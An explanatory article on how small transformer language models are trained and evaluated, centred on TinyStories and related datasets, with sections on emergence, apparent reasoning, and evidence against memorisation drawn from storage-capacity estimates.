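# Generalisation and emergence in small transformers trained on simple language

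## Small transformers, how they are trained, and what a theory must explain

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each word that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Large ones have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers also train transformers with a few thousand to a few hundred million parameters on deliberately simple material, such as children's stories, sentences from artificial grammars, or sums. These small models often do well on text that was not in their training data, and some solve problems that a person would work through in several steps. Often an ability appears quite suddenly. Explanations so far are partial, and they come from statistics and optimisation theory as much as from linguistics.

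### From a line of text to a prediction

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) uses the unfinished sentence "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for" to show how much knowledge a good guess at the next word requires. Completing the sentence takes grammar, but also the knowledge that hungry people want food and that a snack is food.

A program first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are nine, counting the comma. The tokens come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which has 10,000 entries in Eldan and Li's models. For each token the transformer looks up an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that stands for that token, and combines it with information about the token's position. Every later layer adds something to these lists of numbers, or vectors. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream.

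Attention moves information between positions. An attention head is at heart a weighted sum, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, with complications in how it sets the weights. From the vector at each position the head computes three further vectors, each through its own matrix of parameters: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $i$, the head compares the query there with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

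$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing too large. The sum leaves out later tokens, because otherwise the model would have access to the word it must predict. Suppose that at the position of "for" a head's score is 3 for "hungry" and 0 for the other eight tokens. Then "hungry" gets a weight of about 0.72 and each of the others about 0.04, so the head adds mostly information about hunger to the residual stream at "for". Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel, and they can specialise. For example, one head can attend to the preceding token and another to the subject of the verb.

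A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer, with some rescaling in between, make up a block. Large models stack dozens of blocks, while a small one may have only one.

After the last block, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, which the attention formula above also uses, converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives an example with four words, in which the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write a story, a program repeatedly runs the model, draws one token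 according to the resulting probabilities and appends it to the text.

### Loss and entropy

The loss measures how well the probabilities fit real text. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "food" a probability of 0.25 after "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", and the story does go on with "food", the loss is $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits. A probability of 0.5 would have cost 1 bit and certainty nothing. A model that spread its probability evenly over 10,000 tokens would pay about 13.3 bits every time. The loss of the model is the average over all tokens in a text. (Many papers use natural logarithms, in which case 2 bits become about 1.39 "nats".)

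No model can bring the average loss down to zero on ordinary text, because the same opening can continue in different ways. Suppose that in the stories this one continues with "food" half the time, with "a" a quarter of the time, and with "something" and "his" an eighth of the time each. A model that knew these frequencies exactly would still pay, on average,

$$H(p) = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits.}$$

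This quantity is the entropy of the next token. A model that gives each of the four continuations a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits whichever one occurs, which is 0.25 bits more than the entropy. In general, the average loss of a model $q$ equals the entropy $H(p)$ plus a divergence $D(p\|q)$, the extra loss from using $q$ when the true frequencies are $p$. The divergence is never negative, so no model of any size can have an average loss below the entropy. The proof in the Charles University lecture slides *Statistical methods in NLP* applies Jensen's inequality to the logarithm.

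Researchers can often calculate the lowest possible loss for artificial data, but nobody knows it exactly for children's stories. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained transformers on 32-bit strings in which the first 16 bits were random and a fixed rule determined the other 16. The first bit is given and each of the next 15 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss cannot fall below 15/32, or about 0.47 bits per token.

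### Gradient descent, parameters and inductive bias

Training starts from random parameter values, and the first predictions are accordingly useless. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare what happens next to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised around 1950: a player guesses a text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. In a transformer the correction takes the form of gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. All parameters then move a small step the other way,

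$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times, each time on a fresh batch of text.

A single step is easy to work out if we treat the scores of the four continuations as the parameters. All start at 0, so each continuation has a probability of 0.25. With natural logarithms, the gradient for each score is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if the token is the right one. If "food" is right, a step with $\eta = 1$ raises its score to 0.75 and lowers the other three to −0.25. The probability of "food" rises to 0.48, and its loss drops from 2 bits to just under 1.1. When the sentence appears later with another ending, the step raises that ending's score and lowers the score of "food". The steps cancel on average only when the model's probabilities match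 the frequencies in the data, and at that point the loss equals the entropy. In a real network all the scores depend on the same parameters, so a correction for Jack's sentence also changes the predictions for other sentences. Without this sharing, training could not improve predictions for sentences the model has not seen.

A model's parameter count is the number of values that gradient descent can adjust. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 entries, each block had eight heads with queries, keys and values of length 64, and the feed-forward layer expanded the vector to 2,048 entries and then reduced it to 512. Each block therefore had about 1 million parameters for attention and 2.1 million for the feed-forward layer. Parameter counts help compare the size of models and the compute they need, but they don't explain why a model does well on new text.

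One reason is that a large network can fit the same training data in many ways. For example, a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has only two parameters. If its single training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2, any pair of parameters that sums to 2 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both parameters by the same amount at each step, so it ends at (1, 1). For the new input (1, 0), that solution predicts 1, whereas the solution (2, 0), which also fits perfectly, predicts 2. The starting point and the update rule determine which solution training reaches. A preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well is called an inductive bias, and it can also come from the architecture. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a wide range of networks share a bias towards learning simple functions before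 complicated ones.

### Three grades of generalisation

Generalisation means good performance on text that was not in the training data, and how impressive it is depends on how the new text differs. The easiest test uses similar text, such as stories the researchers held back from the same collection. A harder test combines familiar parts in new ways. An even harder test uses longer texts, or problems that need more steps, than any in training.

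*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates the difference with an exercise on strings of letters. The model learns to replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then move the first letter to the end. APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN. A model that had only stored this answer would still get it right, so testing it on APPL does not measure generalisation. PALP contains the same letters in a new order, and a model that has learned the rule should produce NYCC. A longer string or a third operation tests whether the rule extends. The exercise also includes APPY, which contains a letter absent from the training strings. Failure on APPY is harder to interpret because letters are arbitrary symbols to the model. Unless another example gives the replacement for Y, the data do not determine the answer.

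For its proofs, *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) defines generalisation as making no errors on certain unseen sequences. A model trained on sequences of up to $T$ tokens generalises compositionally if it makes no errors on sequences of up to $T$ tokens that combine tokens in ways the training distribution never does. For length generalisation, the test sequences are longer than $T$. Experimenters usually accept high accuracy instead. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives a finer classification of six types, including transfer between languages and between tasks, which hardly arise for a model trained on only one kind of simple text.

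### Two senses of emergence, and apparent reasoning

Emergence is the appearance of an ability that was absent before. Here the word can refer to a single training run, in which a model fails at something for thousands of steps and then succeeds, or to a comparison between models or datasets of different sizes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses the influential 2022 definition by Jason Wei and colleagues, which is of the second kind. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. In a standard example, a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%.

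Baherwani and colleagues observed both kinds in the same models. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and with ten random initialisations of each. One test used a repeating list of numbers, in which the most probable next token after "1 ... 9 1 ... 8" should be 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models with different initialisations learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Size therefore affected how early and how reliably an abrupt change happened during training, but someone who compared one finished small model with one finished large model might well have reported a size threshold. The abruptness does not seem to result from pass-or-fail scoring, which can make gradual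 progress look like a jump, because the probability of the right token also stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

Krakauer and colleagues think both uses are too loose. In physics, emergence means that a system has a new, shorter description that still predicts its behaviour, just as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking its molecules. They would reserve the word for cases where a network's success at a task comes with new, simplified internal representations, which a jump in accuracy alone cannot establish.

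The term "reasoning" needs similar care. In another of Eldan and Li's prompts, Lily wants either a cat or a dog, her mother does not let her get a dog, "so instead she ...". A model that continues with a cat shows apparent reasoning, meaning that its output is one a person would reach by inference, here by eliminating an option. The output alone does not show whether the network has a procedure that works for any two options or has only learned that a cat usually follows a refused dog in children's stories. Testing the model on unfamiliar pairs of options or examining its computation could distinguish these possibilities. It is also disputed whether a general procedure would count as reasoning, but experiments on small models can proceed without settling this.

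### What a theory has to explain

There are four questions here, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Why does optimisation succeed? The loss of a transformer, as a function of its parameters, is not a single bowl, so going downhill carries no general guarantee of ending anywhere good.
2. Why does the solution that gradient descent finds generalise, when other solutions fit the training data equally well and fail on everything else?
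3. Why do abilities arrive in a certain order, and often suddenly, although each training step changes the parameters only slightly?
4. What computation has the model learned?

A proof that gradient descent always reaches the lowest possible training loss would answer the question about optimisation but would not explain generalisation, because it would also apply to a network that had only memorised its training sentences. Likewise, a complete diagram of how a trained network adds two numbers would not explain why training produced that mechanism, or why it did so late in the run.

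Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, divides the theory of deep learning somewhat differently. His first question is which functions a network can represent efficiently. When a small transformer already performs a task well, we know a solution exists at that size, so the more interesting question is how training found it. Zhao's questions about optimisation and generalisation correspond closely to the first two in the list, while he places sudden abilities and internal mechanisms together in a large final group of modern phenomena. Simon and colleagues, who hope for a "mechanics" of learning modelled on physics, stress how unusual it is that the update rule is explicit and every parameter can be measured, yet networks optimise and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee. They see complexity as the obstacle, since nothing about the process is hidden.

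### Why small models and simple text

Small models are simpler than large ones and cheap to train. Eldan and Li could typically train a model that writes coherent children's stories in less than a day on a single graphics processor. Researchers can therefore train such a model fifty times, which would be unaffordable with a model that costs many millions of dollars to train. By repeating a run with different random starting values, or changing one ingredient at a time, they can find out whether a sudden improvement is a regular feature of training or an accident of one run.

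Another advantage of simple data is that the researcher may know the exact rule behind them. In the 32-bit strings of Baherwani and colleagues, each of the last 16 bits depends on just three of the first 16, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. The researchers chose which three, so they know which positions a successful attention head should attend to. When they trained a one-block transformer, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped, each time as the model learned the rule for one output bit. When they artificially raised the attention scores of the correct positions, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. This is good evidence that finding the right positions was the slow part. The same experiment is impossible on ordinary English because no one can write down a uniquely correct attention pattern for it.

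However, a rule of this kind may be unlike anything in real language. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they expect a mechanics suited to realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If they are right, some of what small models do will be peculiar to small models, and only experiments on larger models can identify which parts.

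## TinyStories: coherent stories from models with a few million parameters

Until 2023, language models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, could rarely continue an English text for more than a few words before it stopped making sense. Eldan and Li saw two possible reasons. Writing coherent English might require a larger network, or these models might have used up their limited capacity on the enormous range of topics in internet text. To find out, they trained small transformers on TinyStories, a dataset of stories with ordinary grammar, everyday facts and simple plots, but with a vocabulary that a child of three or four would understand.

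### Building the dataset and the models

According to Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age*, Eldan had the idea after reading a story to his five-year-old daughter. He and Li used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's large models at the time, to write roughly two million stories, far too many to commission from human writers. But a large model repeats itself when given only a general prompt. When Eldan simply asked GPT-4 for stories suitable for four-year-olds, about a fifth of them were about children who go to the park and are scared of the slides.

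To vary the stories, TinyStories used a list of about 1,500 basic words. For each story, a program randomly chose a verb, a noun and an adjective, along with features such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. The large model then had to fit all of them into a few simple paragraphs. For example, "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with a dialogue and a bad ending, produced a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house before thunder brings the roof down. If the list were split evenly between the three kinds of word, there would be $500^3$, or 125 million, possible triples, so two million stories would seldom repeat one.

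A variant called TinyStories-Instruct precedes each story with a random selection from four types of instruction: words to include, features the story should have, a sentence it must contain, and a summary of one or two lines. A model trained on this variant learns to write stories that follow the instructions, and researchers can control which types appear together in the training data.

Eldan and Li varied the number of layers (blocks) from 1 to 12 and the width, meaning the length of the residual stream vectors, from 64 to 1,024. By their count, the models had between about 1 million and 80 million parameters, but such counts depend heavily on the vocabulary. A block of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters, so eight blocks of width 256 have 6.3 million. Embeddings for 10,000 tokens add 2.6 million, which keeps the total below 10 million, but embeddings for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would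 add 12.9 million. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) points out that the public model named TinyStories-33M has the larger vocabulary and a total of 68 million parameters. The TinyStories model sizes given here are Eldan and Li's labels.

### Grades from GPT-4

A story has no single correct continuation, so Eldan and Li used GPT-4 to grade the models' writing. They wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stop mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 first commented on each completion and then marked it out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The table gives the average marks for the eight-layer models and some others, along with their loss on stories outside the training data.

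| Model | Loss | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 8 layers | 2.08 | 6.14 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| Width 128, 8 layers | 1.65 | 7.23 | 5.97 | 7.10 |
| Width 256, 8 layers | 1.38 | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 |
| Width 512, 8 layers | 1.20 | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 1.18 | 8.62 | 7.02 | 9.34 |
| Width 768, 1 layer | 1.54 | 7.35 | 6.00 | 7.25 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | – | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
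| GPT-4 | – | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

Chandra Bhagavatula, a researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Quanta Magazine that he would have liked to see GPT-4's grades compared with those of human graders, because GPT-4 may favour models that it helped to train. He did not expect this to distort comparisons among the TinyStories models. Later research gives some support to using language models as graders. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, found that language models beat other automatic measures at comparing whole story-writing systems, although they explained their ratings poorly. Grades for single stories are noisier. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), the best of three model graders had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human raters on 200 stories. The humans agreed no better with each other,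 with an average correlation of 0.40 between one rater and the median of the other two.

Each mark in Eldan and Li's table is an average over about 500 completions, which removes most of the random disagreement but not any consistent bias. The loss, a check that doesn't depend on a grader, falls as the marks rise. The ranking of the TinyStories models is therefore fairly reliable.

The comparison with GPT-2 is more open to bias. An eight-layer model of width 128, with fewer than 3 million parameters, scored higher on all three marks than a GPT-2 with 774 million. Eldan and Li also show completions by GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but leave it out of their table of marks. In one prompt, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A TinyStories model with 28 million parameters continues with bitter soup, an apology, and bread and cheese in place of the soup. In GPT2-XL's version,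 the soup is "too old", and someone then shouts that they like it "old and fresh".

The small model's output is clearly better than GPT-2's, but the comparison was uneven. Timothy Nguyen, then at DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2 had learned from very different data and that a toddler trained only on toddler tasks might beat an adult at them. The result therefore doesn't show that small networks are better than large ones in general, but it largely answers Eldan and Li's original question. A few million parameters are enough for coherent English about a narrow world, and gradient descent finds suitable values for them, although the experiment doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeds.

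### Grammar, consistency, creativity

During training, the grammar mark levelled off while the marks for consistency and creativity were still rising. Eldan told Quanta Magazine that this was because a language model has as much incentive to get "I want to have" right as "ice cream", whereas a child cares only about the ice cream. The loss counts every token equally, and grammatical patterns recur in every sentence, while a character's name or the cause of her trouble matters at only a few positions. This plausibly explains part of why grammar levelled off first, but Eldan and Li did not test it.

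Eldan and Li also concluded that grammar needs a smaller model than consistency does. The evidence is weaker here, because a six for grammar need not reflect the same skill as a six for consistency. They also give rescaled marks, on which the weakest model gets 0 and GPT-4 gets 1. On this scale, the eight-layer model of width 64 gets 0.41 for grammar and 0.31 for consistency, while the one of width 256 gets 0.77 and 0.75. Eight-layer models of every width get a higher mark for grammar than for consistency, but the gap is at most 0.05 at widths above 64. Marks for creativity are clearly lower, with no model except GPT-4 getting more than 0.80, while the best marks for grammar and consistency among the other models are 0.97 and 0.92.

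The largest single jump is in consistency. When the width of an eight-layer model doubles from 64 to 128, its score rises from 4.45 to 7.10, while each of the next two doublings adds only about 0.9. Eldan and Li call this emergence, meaning a difference between model sizes. They trained no models with widths between 64 and 128, so their table doesn't show whether the change is abrupt. Width alone is not enough for a high score, since a two-layer model of width 128 gets only 4.75, the same as a twelve-layer model of width 64.

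Eldan and Li concluded that knowing facts depends more on a model's width, and keeping track of context more on its depth. They tried nine prompts about everyday facts and six that require keeping track of the context, such as which pocket holds the candy. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters got some of the facts right but none of the context prompts. By their assessment, an eight-layer model of width 64 got no facts right but kept track of the context several times. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were so few prompts and the two models differed twentyfold in size.

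On TinyStories-Instruct, adding a second layer at width 768 raised the score for following instructions from 5.81 to 7.97, but the score for a sensible plot only from 6.44 to 7.34. The instruction score also rose more than the plot score at width 1,024. A second layer can use information that the first has already moved between positions, which may be what a model needs to match a story to instructions given much earlier.

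Eldan and Li also examined the 16 attention heads of a one-layer model. Several heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back, while others attended to tokens based on their content. In a story about a lost banana, one head attended from "the" and "a" to "banana", and another attended mostly to the names Tom and Lucy. These patterns are a first clue to what the model has learned to compute, but they come from a single paragraph, and Eldan and Li did not switch heads off to test which ones the model's predictions depend on.

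### The cat and the dog

One of nine reasoning prompts is a version of the problem about Lily, whose mother won't let her have a dog. This version ends with "so instead she asked". Eldan and Li generated the continuations below by having the models choose the most probable token at every step.

| Model | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, 8 layers | her mom. |
| 2.5 million, 8 layers | her mom if she could have a dog. |
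| 8.3 million, 8 layers | her dad for a dog. |
| 28 million, 8 layers | her dad for a cat. |
| 33 million, 4 layers | her dad for a cat. |
| 33 million, 2 layers | her dad for a dog and her mom said yes. |
| 21 million, 1 layer | her mom again. |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | her dad. They brought her a Chihuahua, and she took to them immediately. |

Among the eight-layer models, the continuation improves with size until it names the remaining option. But asking the other parent for a dog is also reasonable, and many children would do it. The 8.3-million-parameter and 28-million-parameter models may have followed different common plots.

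Results on the other prompts are just as mixed. In one, Jack visits his grandmother at weekends and goes to school on weekdays, and the model must complete a sentence about where he was going last weekend. The model with 28 million parameters completes it with school. The four-layer model with 33 million parameters correctly completes it with his grandmother's house, but in another prompt, where only Jack's father is home, it has Jack greet his mother. Nine prompts with one continuation each are too few to estimate how often either model would succeed on new problems of the same kind. The examples do show that apparent reasoning becomes more frequent with model size, but they don't show that the models have learned a general procedure for eliminating options.

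### Tests against copying

A model could also produce fluent text by memorising its training stories. Eldan and Li distinguish three levels of memorisation. In exact memorisation, the model copies all or much of a story. In simple template matching, it changes names or objects and keeps the rest. In complex template matching, it keeps only an abstract plot and fills in new details.

To test for the first two, they took 100 stories from the training data, kept roughly the first 40% of each and had the models write new endings. A model that had memorised a story should then reproduce its original ending. They measured the overlap between a new ending $T$ and the original $T'$ by the share of adjacent word pairs that recur:

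$$R_2(T,T') = \frac{\text{number of word pairs in } T \text{ that also occur in } T'}{\text{number of word pairs in } T}$$

If the model writes "the dog ran to the park" where the original has "the dog ran to Lily", three of the five word pairs in the new sentence also occur in the original, so the score is 0.6. Most of the model's actual endings had little overlap with the originals. Eldan and Li also searched the whole training set for the closest story to each ending and found that even the closest story was usually quite different. In the one example they print, the closest match has a score of 0.29.

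Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the models' endings do not occur anywhere in the training data. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, also found many new sequences of three to five tokens in the output of small models they trained. New sequences alone are good evidence only against exact copying, because changing one name in a copied story can create up to four new four-word sequences. Word pairs are a better test for name-swapping, because a changed name affects only two pairs, so a copy with new names would still have a high overlap. Together, these measurements make exact memorisation and simple template matching unlikely as general explanations. Calculating how many bits each parameter can store gives a more direct limit on how much the models could copy.

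In a harder test of instruction-following, Eldan and Li removed every training example that combined a word list with a summary. They trained a model with 33 million parameters on the rest, so it saw both types of instruction but never together. They then asked it for a story using the words "come", "road" and "sad" and gave it a summary in which a bus envies a shiny new car, has an operation to go faster and becomes the car's friend. The model's story contains all three words, the envy and the friendship, but leaves out the operation.

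This would be generalisation to a new combination of familiar parts. But Eldan and Li give only one example and no success rate. A model that ignored the word list might have used all three words anyway, because a story about a bus is likely to mention a road, and "come" and "sad" are common in children's stories. A convincing test would use hundreds of prompts with less predictable words and compare the results with stories written from the summaries alone.

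Eldan and Li acknowledge that complex template matching is still possible. In one of their examples, the model is given an opening in which Tim annoys Jen by pointing a noisy toy laser at her doll. In the closest training story, Tom annoys Lila, who also has a doll, by blowing a loud horn. The two stories have the same plot but share few phrases, so word overlap cannot measure their similarity. Eldan and Li also mention that the training stories may already cover practically every plot of this kind, in which case even an excellent writer could not produce a new one.

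It is also unclear whether following a plot template should count as memorisation. A grammar rule is also a template with slots, and applying one to new words is not usually called memorisation. The more abstract a template is, the closer it is to the kind of general rule that researchers studying generalisation hope to find. The overlap tests cannot measure how abstract the models' templates are.

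### Childlike wording or repetitive text?

Many researchers took TinyStories as evidence that networks, like children, learn more easily from simple language, though Eldan and Li did not claim this. Their stories are both easy for a person to read and statistically repetitive, and Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick set out to separate these two kinds of simplicity.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick had an openly available model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write two collections of about a billion tokens each. The prompts for both asked for the same range of plot features, but one called for words a five-year-old would understand, and the other for fiction for college graduates, with vocabulary from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. On a standard readability formula, the first collection is at a second-grade reading level and the second is above ninth grade. They then trained models with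 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on each collection, and also trained models on TinyStories and on filtered web pages. A large Llama model scored the coherence of 1,000 completions from each model, on a scale up to 100.

The largest model trained on the adult stories continued them about as coherently as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Models trained on adult stories also improved faster, scoring above 85 after one pass through the data, while those trained on either collection of children's stories started lower. Models of this size therefore don't need childlike wording to produce coherent stories. The experiment also reproduces Eldan and Li's main finding with a different grader, far more prompts and new data.

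Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick divided the coherence of each model's output by the coherence of its training text. This ratio was close to 1 for all the synthetic collections and much lower for web text. They attribute the difference to the diversity of n-grams, sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens. In collections of roughly a billion tokens, they counted 88 million different four-token sequences in TinyStories, 161 million in the adult stories and 574 million in the web text.

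When we compare stories with web pages, low diversity predicts how soon models become coherent better than readability does, but no one has shown that it is the cause. The results fall into two clusters, synthetic stories and web text, which also differ in subject matter, format and quality. Within the synthetic cluster, the adult stories have almost twice as many different four-token sequences as TinyStories, yet models reached high coherence on them sooner. The grader may account for part of that lead, because it also scored the adult training stories themselves higher (94.4 against 90.1). Researchers have since used TinyStories to test a more exact theory, which predicts a model's learning curve from the statistics of its training text.

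If repetitive data do explain the success, small models should do worse on stories from another source, because only new stories from the same source consist largely of familiar patterns. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did find that their small models became much less coherent when they had to continue text from a different collection. The main exception was between TinyStories and the new children's stories, which came from nearly the same prompts. Most of the generalisation in these experiments is therefore to similar text, which is the easiest kind.

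Simple wording does not prevent memorisation either. In *Design and Analysis of few Million Parameter Transformer-based Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) trained models with up to 28 million parameters on Simple English Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English. Their dataset had about 9.7 million words, compared with hundreds of millions in TinyStories. After 169 passes through the data, the training loss fell below 0.1, far lower than any model could achieve on unfamiliar prose, and the model reproduced the training entries they tried. When they reworded the beginnings, it could not fully reproduce the endings. Further training on two rewordings of 100 entries helped, but with a new wording the model still gave the right ending for only 42 of them. This task partly tests stored facts, so it is not directly comparable with writing a new story, but the results show that a network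 of similar size can memorise a small text it sees many times.

### Successor datasets

Finke and colleagues built SimpleStories to replace TinyStories, which they consider too formulaic. In TinyStories, 59% of stories contain the phrase "once upon a time". They also found this formula in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, where the strongest of some 10 million associations between pairs of tokens ran from the start-of-text marker to "once".

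SimpleStories has about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese, written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specifies a theme, topic, style and narrative device, plus the first word's part of speech and initial letter. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in only 7.5% of the English stories. A model grader scored models trained on SimpleStories, with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters (now including embeddings), higher than TinyStories-33M, although TinyStories-33M nearly matched the best of them on grammar.

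Small models could thus still learn from more varied stories, but their vocabulary also contributed to their performance. The new models use a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens made for these stories. When Finke and colleagues trained a model of the same design with GPT-2's vocabulary, it scored 26.7 points lower out of 100 for coherence. They did not make a vocabulary for TinyStories, so the separate effects of vocabulary and data remain unknown.

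Other groups have applied the method to languages besides English. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) reports coherent output in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali from models with 5 million to 50 million parameters. It finds that the choice of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, affects quality in these languages too. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes Romanian models trained from scratch on very short synthetic tales with a moral. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) extends the method to more Indian languages. Each of its prompts specifies a random character, setting, object and theme for a story of five to eight sentences.

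## Showing that a small language model has not memorised its training text

The overlap tests on TinyStories make word-for-word copying unlikely, but they only compare a sample of the output with the corpus, so they don't show how much the parameters could store. The low loss on held-out stories shows that the models generalise to similar text, but doesn't explain why. Information theory can help with both problems in a way that counting parameters alone cannot. It can be used to compare the size of the corpus with a transformer's storage capacity, and to turn a short description of a model into a limit on its loss.

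### The same network can memorise or generalise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A photograph of a cat was as likely to be labelled "truck" as "cat", so the images gave no information about the labels. A network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same training settings, it also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on test images. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

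The number of parameters cannot explain a difference between two runs of the same network. Nor can a measure that depends only on which functions the network is able to represent. One such measure is Rademacher complexity, which for a class $\mathcal H$ of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\right],$$

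where each $\sigma_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how well the best function in the class can match a series of coin flips. If some function matches every series, the complexity is 1, its highest value, and the resulting guarantee about test error is empty. The random-label results suggest that large networks are close to this extreme.

Explicit measures against overfitting don't explain why the model generalises well either. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, raised test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 86.03%. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states, the learning algorithm generalises well although its model class is not simple.

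Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of true and random labels. The networks fitted all the training labels, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A single network can therefore learn a regularity and store exceptions to it, so evidence that a language model generalises does not rule out that it has also memorised some of its training text.

### How much a transformer can store

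For a language model, the equivalent of random labels is random text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers of the GPT-2 type, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens. They drew every token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits and each string 704. No rule can predict these tokens. If a trained model has a loss of 3 bits per token on its training strings, its parameters must therefore hold the other 8 bits. For $N$ strings of $S$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, the stored information is

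$$\text{memorised bits} = N S \log_2 V - \sum_{\text{strings } x} \left(-\log_2 p(x)\right).$$

The models memorised small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the amount of stored information levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took its highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. They estimate an overall capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not store data.

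At 3.6 bits per parameter, a TinyStories model with 28 million parameters could store about 100 million bits. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, found 29,233 different tokens in TinyStories, with an average of about 16,000 occurrences each, which makes about 470 million tokens. Eldan and Li's eight-layer model of width 512 had a held-out loss of 1.20 nats, or 1.7 bits, per token. At that rate, the corpus amounts to about 800 million bits, eight times what the 28-million-parameter model could store.

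The capacity argument rules out a model that stores the whole corpus word for word. It does not rule out one that stores a tenth of the corpus, about 200,000 stories, or one that does complex template matching with a million stored plot outlines of 100 bits each.

However, a storage limit of 100 million bits does restrict how much memorising particular stories can lower the loss. Spread over 500 million tokens, it amounts to 0.2 bits per token, so stored details could bring the training loss only about 0.2 bits below that of a perfect model of the story source. Guessing uniformly among 10,000 tokens gives a loss of 13.3 bits per token, while the trained model's loss is below 2. Nearly all of the improvement must come from regularities that many stories share, which may include stock phrases and plots as well as grammar.

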